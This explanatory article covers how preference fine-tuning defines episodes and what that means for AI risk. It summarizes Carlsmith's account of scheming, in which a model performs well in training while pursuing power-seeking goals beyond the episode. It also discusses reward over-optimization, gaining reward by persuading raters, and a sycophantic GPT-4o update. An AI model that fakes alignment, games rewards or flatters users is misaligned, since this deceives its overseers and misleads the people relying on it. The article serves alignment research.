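# Episode boundaries in preference fine-tuning of language models

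## How preference fine-tuning works and what an episode is

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, until it predicts that text well. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. In a later stage, called preference fine-tuning, trainers adjust the model so that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer its answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

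In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent's experience is divided into episodes, each with a beginning and an end. In chess, the natural episode is one game. For a chatbot, it could be a single answer, a whole conversation or something longer, and the choice affects which consequences of an answer can influence the model's training. This matters to researchers who study the risks of advanced AI because one influential theory of how AI systems could deceive their trainers depends on whether a model has goals that extend past the end of the episode.

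### From a preference to an update

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of what this stage changes. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

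Part of that difference comes from instruction fine-tuning, an earlier step in which trainers teach the model to predict example answers token by token. RLHF works on whole responses. It also supplies information that example answers lack, namely which of two responses is better, and so which kinds of response to avoid. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), established the standard recipe, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches as canonical.

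Preference fine-tuning starts from a prompt $x$, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The model is treated as a probability distribution over responses, called the policy $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. Because the policy is a distribution, sampling from it twice can give two different responses to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$. A rater then picks the better one. Some trainers also let raters declare a tie, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

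These labels cover only the pairs that someone has compared, while reinforcement learning needs a number for every new response the policy writes. Trainers therefore fit a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a small extra component that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), with $y$ and $y'$ for the two responses, it reads:

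$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each of $N$ pairs, the quantity to minimize is:

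$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below, so wrongly ranked pairs dominate the fit.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the probabilities. A score of 3 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt, which is one reason so many training methods subtract or compare scores before using them.

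The last step changes the policy. Trainers look for parameters $\theta$ that make the average score high while keeping the policy close to a reference policy, usually the instruction-tuned model from which the process started:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

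The term marked KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this penalty as widely adopted. The reason for it is that the reward model is a stand-in, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. A policy that wanders far from familiar text can find responses that score well and that no rater would like, a failure Lambert discusses under the name over-optimization. In practice the penalty can go straight into the reward of each response:

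$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training lowers the score of a response that is much more likely under the current policy than under the reference policy. This penalty does not depend on any other sample.

What remains is to turn rewards into a change of parameters. The basic policy gradient does this with one product per sample:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

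The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The reward $R$ multiplies it, so a large positive reward gives a long step in that direction and a negative reward gives a step the other way. Trainers estimate the average by sampling a batch of responses, scoring each one and averaging the products. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same reward multiplies every token's gradient. The tokens in a good opening therefore get the same credit as those in a bad ending.

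Trainers usually subtract a reference value, the baseline, from the reward, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. The result is called the advantage. Many systems, including InstructGPT, use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of the policy gradient that limits how far a single update can move the policy. Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

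In the policy gradient, events outside the model affect the parameters only through the reward $R$. What a user does after $R$ is fixed, such as acting on bad advice or coming back the next day, does not change that update.

### Two concepts of an episode

In reinforcement learning, an episode is the sequence of actions from a starting state to a terminal state, after which the environment resets. A state is the situation the agent faces, such as a position on a chessboard or the text of a conversation so far. Whoever builds the training environment decides which states start and end an episode. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the InstructGPT environment as ending the episode after a single response and its reward.

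*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later, distinguishes two senses of "episode."

An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that trainers have chosen to call an episode, with reward given at its end. Carlsmith's examples are a game of chess and, for a chatbot trained with RLHF, an interaction with a user. The term implies nothing about the training mechanism.

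The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training punishes the model for failing to optimize. In Carlsmith's account, a consequence of an action falls inside the incentivized episode if it affects a later gradient update. Suppose training runs from January 1 to July 1, 2023. No update can reflect anything that happened more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months. It could be far shorter. If every reward arrives within ten minutes of the action it rewards, and nothing later affects the gradients, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long.

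The two often coincide because trainers tend to pick a unit that ends with a reward, after which the environment resets and the agent's earlier actions have no obvious way to affect what follows. But a unit isn't an episode just because a trainer calls it one. Carlsmith gives the example of a trainer who calls the prediction of a single token "an episode" and concludes that language models never have an incentive to think further ahead. In the usual architecture this is wrong, because the computation at one token also helps predict later ones, and the errors on those later tokens shape it too.

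Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode in calendar time but doubts that a model in training would naturally track time that way. Tokens written, clicks used or steps in a simulation are more readily available measures. If a user waits three days before sending the next message, a reward for the whole conversation covers three days of consequences, while the model's own measure, tokens read and written, barely changes. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes it somewhat more likely that a model's goals will extend beyond the episode, since a goal confined to the episode would have to be confined in calendar time.

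### The agent that can pay tomorrow's agent

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to test whether an intuitive episode is also the incentivized one. Once a day, an agent chooses whether to defect, taking +1 reward for itself, or cooperate, giving +10 to the next day's agent. The trainers call each day an episode. If training pushes the agent toward cooperation, consequences a day later are shaping it, so the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

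Carlsmith, drawing on conversations with the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Rohin Shah, thinks that under at least some algorithms, including the plain policy gradient, an agent won't learn to cooperate just because doing so makes the next day richer, though he calls his understanding hazy. The opposing argument is that rich days bring large rewards, which strengthen whatever behavior came with them, so the habit of cooperating should win over many days. Carlsmith still worries about the case where the agent cannot tell whether yesterday's agent cooperated and the algorithm scales each update by how much the reward exceeded expectation. Rich days would then bring rewards well above expectation, and perhaps the policies that lead to rich days would get stronger reinforcement.

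We can work out this case from the policy gradient. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability one half, and raising a single parameter makes cooperation more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is then +0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting.

| Yesterday's agent | Today's action | Today's reward | Gradient of log-probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
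| cooperated | cooperate | 10 | +0.5 | +5.0 |
| cooperated | defect | 11 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| defected | cooperate | 0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| defected | defect | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Today's two actions are equally likely, so the average update is −0.25, toward defection, whether the model cooperated or defected yesterday. Subtracting the expected reward of 5.5, as in Carlsmith's worry, changes the four products to +2.25, −2.75, −2.75 and +2.25, but both averages stay at −0.25. Yesterday's action produced the ten inherited points, but it gets no credit for them because its update used only yesterday's reward. The algorithm instead credits them to today's action, whether that is cooperation or defection, which makes some updates much larger.

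Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this kind with simple agents and different rewards. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5, so a far-sighted agent should cooperate. The agents were meant to be short-sighted, so the algorithm counted only the current step's reward. With a plain policy gradient, agents almost never learned to cooperate, as expected.

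Two other algorithms behaved differently. One was population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and the procedure periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, this often produced cooperation, even though each agent still learned from one step at a time. Part of the explanation is that selection over several steps favors agents that are benefiting from their earlier cooperation. But cooperation also appeared when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent's current policy is correlated with its recent behavior. A lone defector among cooperators scores well for one step, but its defection then drops its score to the bottom of the population.

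The other exception was Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and mostly picks the action with the higher average. If the previous step were cooperative half the time regardless of the current action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But when an agent mostly repeats its previous action, its cooperative steps mostly follow cooperation and its defections mostly follow defection, which raises the average for cooperating and lowers the one for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agents ended up cooperating most of the time. This required starting the agent in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a nominally short-sighted algorithm can reward behavior over a longer span, but it is only weak evidence that this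 happens often.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, in which the agents rotate through several copies of the environment, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to a different agent. Cooperation fell to near the level of the plain algorithm in most settings, though with ten agents and selection at every step it still reached 20% at times. In Carlsmith's terms, context swapping shortens the incentivized episode by removing the effect of an agent's action on its own later score, without changing the reward for each step.

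Based on these results, Carlsmith warns that any extra layer of selection on top of the gradient updates can lengthen the incentivized episode. In one example, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, after which the trainers keep only the winner of the last game. Even researchers who try out learning algorithms and keep the ones that work add such a layer, though Carlsmith thinks this selection is too weak compared with gradient descent to matter much.

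### Why the boundary matters for scheming

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs after the episode. A schemer must therefore have a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about consequences after the end of the incentivized episode. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming is about 25% for a model that is somewhat above human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has gone through pretraining and RLHF on long, varied real-world tasks. A model that wants only reward within the episode can also be dangerous, and might try to seize control of the reward process, but Carlsmith regards schemers as the scariest type. Carlsmith suggests training away long-range goals by offering a model a trade, such as fewer gold coins now for more coins after the episode, and penalizing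 it for accepting. This test should come before the model understands that it is in training, since a schemer would then know to refuse. The test works only if the later coins fall outside the span that training rewards. If trainers have placed the boundary too early, the later coins affect the updates, and training can strengthen the long-range goals they meant to remove.

### Does the definition prove too much?

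In the same report, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect that beyond-episode goals will not arise naturally. By definition, the gradients do not directly push the model toward such goals, and they penalize the goals whenever pursuing them reduces reward within the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and spends them writing an impassioned letter to the world, urging someone to solve it within the next century. The model gets no reward for the problem, and training corrects the behavior.

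On the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, a commenter on the section objected to the first half, calling the concept of the incentivized episode confused. The commenter accepts that only the episode does the incentivizing, because the gradients come from what happened inside it, but argues that what those gradients incentivize is an open question that no definition can answer. The commenter would rename it the "incentivizing episode", since we do know that the episode creates the incentives.

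In the commenter's example, the episode ends at an arbitrary time $t$, and before $t$ the model is rewarded for whatever behavior best indicates that it cares about what happens after $t$. Alternatively, researchers with superb tools for reading a model's internal workings could reward the internal patterns that constitute such caring. In either case, training would be aimed at a beyond-episode goal, yet by Carlsmith's definition it would not directly push the model toward one. The commenter admits that the example is contrived. The worry is that ordinary rewards may do something similar by accident, and that the definition would hide it.

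The commenter also doesn't think the word "directly" helps. Someone who keeps a number $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, whichever of the two they had in mind. Similarly, an update changes how the model behaves both inside and outside the episode, and the change outside is just as direct a result, only harder to foresee. On this view, the pressure toward a beyond-episode goal depends on how reliably that goal goes together with good performance in the episode. If models that score well are merely more likely to have such a goal, training already exerts pressure toward it, and no one has to show that high scores require it.

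Carlsmith points out that a model trying to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes may earn the same reward in training as a model that wants as many as possible for all time, and that training may then settle on the second goal because it is simpler. Similarly, evolution has had only a few billion years to select for anything, yet some humans care about what happens a trillion years from now. Carlsmith also allows that a longer-term goal might earn more reward than a shorter-term one. For example, a company could reward a model each week for decisions that look likely to raise long-term profit. If the overseers judge well enough, the policy with the highest reward may be the one that really aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith grants that here it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model toward the long-term goal, but still classes the goal as beyond-episode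 and admits that a precise definition "might get tricky".

The hardest case involves forecasts. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who perfectly predicts how many gold coins an action will bring and rewards the action before the coins arrive. The updates would be identical to those from waiting and counting. Carlsmith nevertheless restricts the incentivized episode to what he calls causal sensitivity, where a consequence happens first and then affects the gradient, so predicted consequences do not count. He offers this as a stipulation, invites others to find something more exact, and has not answered the comment in the thread below it.

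The objection is right that we can't infer a model's goals from the definition of an episode. The rewarded behavior may fit best with longer-range goals, even though no gradient depended on events after the episode. Carlsmith's other point still holds because it doesn't rely on the definition. Training does penalize a long-range goal that reduces reward within the episode, as in the letter-writing example.

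Preference fine-tuning shows why the restriction to real causes is still worth keeping. Raters often judge responses by predicting their consequences. Someone who picks the sounder of two retirement plans is predicting outcomes thirty years away, and that judgment is used to update the policy long before anyone retires. Training on such labels can favor a model that plans for the distant future, but it favors plans that raters expect to work. A plan that looks good and fails in its twentieth year earns as much reward as one that looks equally good and succeeds. If the updates waited for the actual outcomes, the two plans would earn different rewards. A model trained on forecasts can also gain reward by persuading the rater, which doesn't help the retiree. The causal reading of the incentivized episode captures this substantive difference between training on real events and training on predictions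 of them.

That reading is also practical, because the causal span can largely be found by tracing the score through the training procedure. Carlsmith recommends running experiments and looking closely at the details of a training process, which in theory should reveal many if not all of its incentives. For the causal span, the first thing to check is what receives the score, which could be a single response, a conversation, or something that happened afterwards. The second is which actions' log-probabilities the score multiplies, since a later reward shapes an earlier action only if it reaches that action's gradient. The third is which other samples affect the score. In Carlsmith's example, each day's reward multiplies only the log-probability of that day's action, so the plain policy gradient keeps the episode to one day. Population-based training keeps that product but adds a comparison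 with other agents' scores, and in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues that was enough to teach agents to cooperate.

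## One response as one episode

Most preference fine-tuning rewards single responses. The model reads a prompt, writes one answer and receives one score, and training moves on to an unrelated prompt. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler picks a machine, pulls the lever and gets a payout, and one pull has no effect on the next. In the contextual version, the gambler first gets information that helps in choosing a machine.

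### The bandit formulation

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, define the contextual bandit as a decision process with horizon 1. The horizon is the number of actions in an episode. For a language model, the context is the prompt $x$, the single action is the entire response $y$, and the reward follows at once:

$$x \sim \mathcal{D}, \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{reward } R(x,y), \qquad \text{end of episode}$$

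Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the trainers' collection of prompts. The next prompt comes from $\mathcal{D}$ whatever the model wrote, so a response cannot make the next episode better or worse. In Carlsmith's thought experiment, by contrast, the agent could pay the next day's agent.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describes "a bandit environment" in which each episode starts with a customer's prompt, drawn at random, and the model writes one answer. The environment then returns the reward model's score and "ends the episode". OpenAI trained for 256,000 such episodes on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the model answered each prompt about eight times. No response could exceed 1,000 tokens.

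### The same episode, one token at a time

Many papers describe this training as a process with hundreds of actions. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, lay out the version that goes with PPO. The prompt is the starting state. Each token is an action, and the state after it is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The reward model's score arrives only with the special token that ends the response. Every token also carries its own share of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. With $s_t$ for the text before token $y_t$, and $T$ for the number of tokens, the reward at step $t$ is:

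$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. InstructGPT applied no discount, which amounts to $\gamma = 1$. The rewards then simply add up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y)$$

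Since the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to that of the response, the total is exactly the reward in the bandit description.

A discount would make the return at earlier tokens differ from the final score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a response of 200 tokens, the return at the first token would be only about 14% of the score, so a short answer would have a larger return than a long one with the same positive score. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last token would get any credit for the score. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that RLHF becomes a contextual bandit because it has no discount and no further actions after the sequence ends.

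*RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that the equivalence also needs deterministic transitions. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added. Nothing outside the model intervenes between the first token and the last, so writing 200 tokens amounts to one draw from the set of possible responses. In a conversation, however, the model doesn't control the user's replies between its messages.

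Algorithms can perform differently even when their returns are equal. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how well a partial response will turn out, and uses those estimates to reduce noise. Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relied on these estimates instead of the actual final score, and found that reward fell steadily as reliance grew. Across their datasets and models, the basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and they concluded that modeling partial responses is unnecessary in this setting. Implementations mix the response-level and token-level views. Lambert shows code that computes one advantage for the whole response and copies it to every token, and notes that the score belongs to the entire response even in the token-level view.

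The tokens of one response therefore all belong to one episode. Training credits the first sentence of an answer for reward that comes from the last paragraph, so it can favor an opening that helps only much later in the same message. Treating each token as a separate episode would be the mistake that Carlsmith describes for pretraining.

### How conversations become single responses

Chat data usually contain several turns, and trainers need a way to fit them into a format with one action. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe the common way. Take a conversation $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots, x_H, y_H$, in which the user writes each $x$ and an assistant writes each $y$. Everything up to the user's last message becomes one long prompt, and only the last response is trained:

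$$x := (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{H-1}, y_{H-1}, x_H), \qquad y := y_H$$

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) defines single-turn training as generating one response to a conversation history from the dataset and scoring that response. The model did not necessarily write the earlier answers in that history, so it may train on conversations unlike its own, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

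"Multi-turn data" in a report may mean only that the prompts are long. Earlier turns come before the action, so adding more of them does not lengthen the episode. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, similarly distinguishes static benchmarks, where the history is fixed in advance, from interactive ones, where the user's next message depends on what the model just wrote.

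Single-response training therefore gives no reward for the user's next message, the model's answer to it, or whether the user's problem was eventually solved. A log may contain a real next message, but the user wrote it in reply to the logged answer, not the one the model has just written. Cutting the log at every user message turns one conversation into several episodes. The first answer is the action in one episode and fixed context in the rest, so it never gets credit for the conversation it led to.

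### An example with a clarifying question

Suppose a user asks, "How much is 500 dollars in euros?" Half of the people who ask this mean US dollars and half mean Canadian dollars. The model can convert from US dollars straight away or ask which currency the user means. Suppose a rater who sees only the first response gives the direct answer 7 points out of 10, because it looks complete, and the clarifying question 4, because it contains no answer yet. Another rater reads the whole conversation, including the user's reply and the model's second message.

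| First response | Score of first response alone | Whole conversation, US dollars meant | Whole conversation, Canadian dollars meant | Average for whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Clarifying question | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Asking the question leads to the better conversation, which scores 8, compared with 6 for answering directly. If the model asks with probability one half, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for asking and −0.5 for answering directly, as in the cooperation example. The bandit update multiplies these gradients by the scores for the single responses, which gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ and $7 \times (-0.5) = -3.5$. The average is −0.75, so training pushes the model away from asking. Multiplying the same gradients by the scores for whole conversations would give 4 and −3, and the average of +0.5 would push the model toward asking.

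With a step size of 1, the first update lowers the probability of asking from 50% to 32%, and the second lowers it to 20%. The penalty for leaving the reference policy limits this drop but doesn't reverse it. If the reference policy asks half the time and $\beta = 3$, the objective is highest when the odds of asking are $e^{(4-7)/3}$ to 1, a probability of 27%. With whole-conversation scores, the odds would be $e^{(8-6)/3}$ to 1, a probability of 66%.

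The numbers are invented, but researchers suspect something like this happens in practice. Lang and colleagues argue that a rater can hardly tell whether a question or a direct answer is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the model does next. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that current models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters who see only the conversation so far prefer complete but presumptuous answers.

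The experiment used factual questions, many of which had several correct answers depending on the interpretation. For each question the model considered asking the user, a simulated user replied, the model gave a final answer, and the label depended on whether that answer matched what the user wanted. A comparison version ranked the same candidates with an existing reward model, built from 3.8 million preferences over single responses. The measure was F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its own answers that are right. Labels based on the later turn gave a higher F1 than the reward model's rankings, with 32.8 against 28.3 for Llama 2, 36.5 against 30.9 for Llama 3, and 33.9 against 29.5 for Gemma.

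Both versions always asked something, so this comparison concerns which question to ask, not whether to ask. In a test closer to the currency example, Zhang and colleagues let a model choose between asking and answering, and trained it on labels from the later turn. The average number of model turns rose from 1.12 to 1.56 for Llama 2, with smaller rises for the other two models. They didn't train the same choice on single-response labels, so their test didn't directly examine the plausible claim that such labels discourage questions.

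### Raters who look ahead

The example assumed a rater who judges the first response as it stands. A more thoughtful rater would imagine the rest of the conversation, expect 6 points for the direct answer and 8 for the clarifying question, and give those scores immediately. The update would then be +0.5, the same as if it had come after the conversation ended. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT encouraged this a little by listing asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. But raters can only predict so much. OpenAI had also asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

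Carlsmith's definition of an episode leaves out predicted consequences, so the episode in this case still ends with the response. But he notes that using forecasts is one way to train models to plan far ahead even when episodes are fairly short.

The classification is useful when forecasts go wrong. Suppose that 40% of users leave when asked which dollars they mean, and that such a conversation is worth 2 points. The question is then worth $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5.6$, slightly less than the direct answer's 6, and training on the actual conversations would give an update of −0.1. But a rater who doesn't know that users leave will keep giving the question 8. Departures never affect the gradient, so training will keep pushing toward the question at +0.5 however many users leave.

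A reward model trained on real outcomes can also make the forecast. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) deploys a policy, logs complete conversations, and records the total reward that followed each response. It then trains a reward model to predict that total. This predictor is a Q-function, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which gives the expected reward from the rest of the conversation if the language model sends response $a$ in situation $s$ and then continues with its current policy $\pi$. In the currency example, $Q^{\pi}$ would be 6 for the direct answer and 8 for the question. Ordinary single-response training then uses $Q^{\pi}$ as its score, without involving a user.

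Jiang and colleagues prove that this can improve whole conversations. If a new policy $\pi'$ does at least as well as the old one on every single response, as judged by $Q^{\pi}$, then it does at least as well over the conversation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big] \text{ for all } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi'}(s_0) \ge V^{\pi}(s_0) \text{ for every starting state } s_0$$

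$V$ is the expected reward over the whole conversation. By the policy improvement theorem, using the new policy for one response and then returning to the old one cannot lower this expected reward. The same is true if the new policy also writes the next response, and so on to the end of the conversation. The guarantee assumes an accurate $Q^{\pi}$. A learned estimate is reliable only for responses like those the deployed policy sent, so Jiang and colleagues alternate between deployment and training.

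Each update in this scheme has the form of a bandit update, but by Carlsmith's causal test the episode is longer than one response. The deployed model sent a message, a customer bought something or didn't, and that outcome shaped the reward model and, through it, the later gradients. Because the outcomes of the model's own earlier responses affected its training, the incentivized episode extends to the end of the logged conversation. If users leave when the model asks them a question, the next round of logs will record it and the score will fall. By the same test, the episode also extends past one response with Zhang and colleagues' labels, though less far, because the simulated user replies before the label is assigned.

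OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more eager to please, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because users rate a response after receiving it, the causal span extends past the response, but only as far as the user's first reaction.

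Carlsmith's definition therefore marks the point after which real events can no longer correct the training. It is a poor guide to how far ahead a trained model will plan, because a good forecaster can reward planning over a whole conversation even when each update covers only one response. MONA, a method for training agents, deliberately separates the length of the update from how far ahead the model plans. It rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast and keeps later outcomes out of the update.

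### How common single-response training is

Recent papers and model reports mostly suggest that one response is usually treated as one episode, though no one has published a count. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) states that most existing reinforcement learning methods for language models cover only the single-turn setting, which it describes as an episode with one turn. OpenAI's account of how it trained ChatGPT in 2025 describes giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them and updating the model. It doesn't specify whether a "response" could include a simulated conversation.

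The descriptions in 2026 are often more specific. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained the model for open-ended chat by cutting every conversation down to the user's first message. An AI judge then compared the model's reply with a fixed reference answer. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) covers spoken dialogue over many turns, but its reward model compares one response with a reference response in the same dialogue context. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes only the prompts from a public preference dataset and scores the model's new responses with an open reward model. This stage comes last so that the model has less time to learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The last stage of *Ministral 3* (2026) also uses a reward model, which scores the model's outputs after the developers have removed its reasoning.

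Longer episodes appear mainly where a program can check the result. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes using both single-step and full-task episodes to train one model to call software tools. In a single-step episode, the model produces one step, and a rule compares it with the correct call. In a full-task episode, the model completes the entire task and receives a reward for finishing it. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) also mixes the two, because rewards that come only at the end of a long task are rare and give little guidance. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, then on general ones, so the long tasks have their own stage.

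## A whole conversation as one episode

Trainers can also wait until a conversation ends to give the reward. All the model's responses in the conversation then belong to one episode, and the final score can make any of them more or less likely. The description of the task must also account for the user, who now acts between the model's actions.

### The transcript as the state

Gao and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning for a task with several actions in a row. The user opens with $x_1$, the model answers with $y_1$, and the two alternate for $H$ turns. At turn $h$, the state $s_h$ is everything written so far, ending with the user's latest message $x_h$.

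The action is the model's whole next response, $y_h$. The user's next message is a random draw, $x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$, where $T$ describes how users tend to reply at that point. After the model's last response, a reward model gives the finished transcript, $s_{H+1}$, a single score, $r(s_{H+1})$. With $H = 1$, this is the contextual bandit again.

The user's private intent isn't in the transcript, so it enters only as randomness in $T$. In the currency example, a model that asks which dollars the user means will get the reply "US" half the time and "Canadian" the other half.

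The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages, with $\rho$ for the distribution of opening messages:

$$p_\theta = \rho(x_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}T(x_{h+1} \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. Only the terms with $\pi_\theta$ depend on the model's parameters, so the user's terms vanish from the gradient. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the policy gradient is:

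$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(s_{H+1})\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid s_h)\Big]$$

A single score for the whole conversation multiplies the gradient of every response, so an opening message can get credit for a sale ten turns later. *MIMESIS* (2026) follows this pattern, training a model in conversation with a learned simulation of a user. The model reads the user's messages and the outputs of software tools, but the loss excludes them.

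By Carlsmith's causal test, the incentivized episode now runs from each response to the end of the conversation. The user's reactions and the model's later answers come before the score and affect it. The episode ends there because the next conversation starts from a prompt that no earlier response could influence.

To judge a single response within this longer episode, trainers can use the Q-value from the previous section. When the only reward comes at the end, it is the expected final score after that response:

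$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\,\big]$$

Replacing $r(s_{H+1})$ with $Q^{\pi}(s_h, y_h)$ in the gradient removes noise without changing the gradient's average, because the Q-value is the average of the final score over all the ways the conversation could continue after $y_h$.

The score for a whole conversation is a noisy training signal. A direct answer scores 9 points when the user happened to mean US dollars, which is more than a clarifying question ever scores, so asking does better only on average over many conversations. In a long conversation, one blunder also receives the same credit from the final score as the nine good responses around it. For this reason, *MICA* (2026), on training models for emotional support, criticizes methods that reduce a dialogue to one reward.

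### Comparing complete conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, want raters to compare finished conversations. They give the example of a seller who asks a very high price, which may look like a blunder but be part of a strategy that raises the final price. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), has the policy hold two conversations from the same opening context. A preference model then takes both transcripts and outputs the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other.

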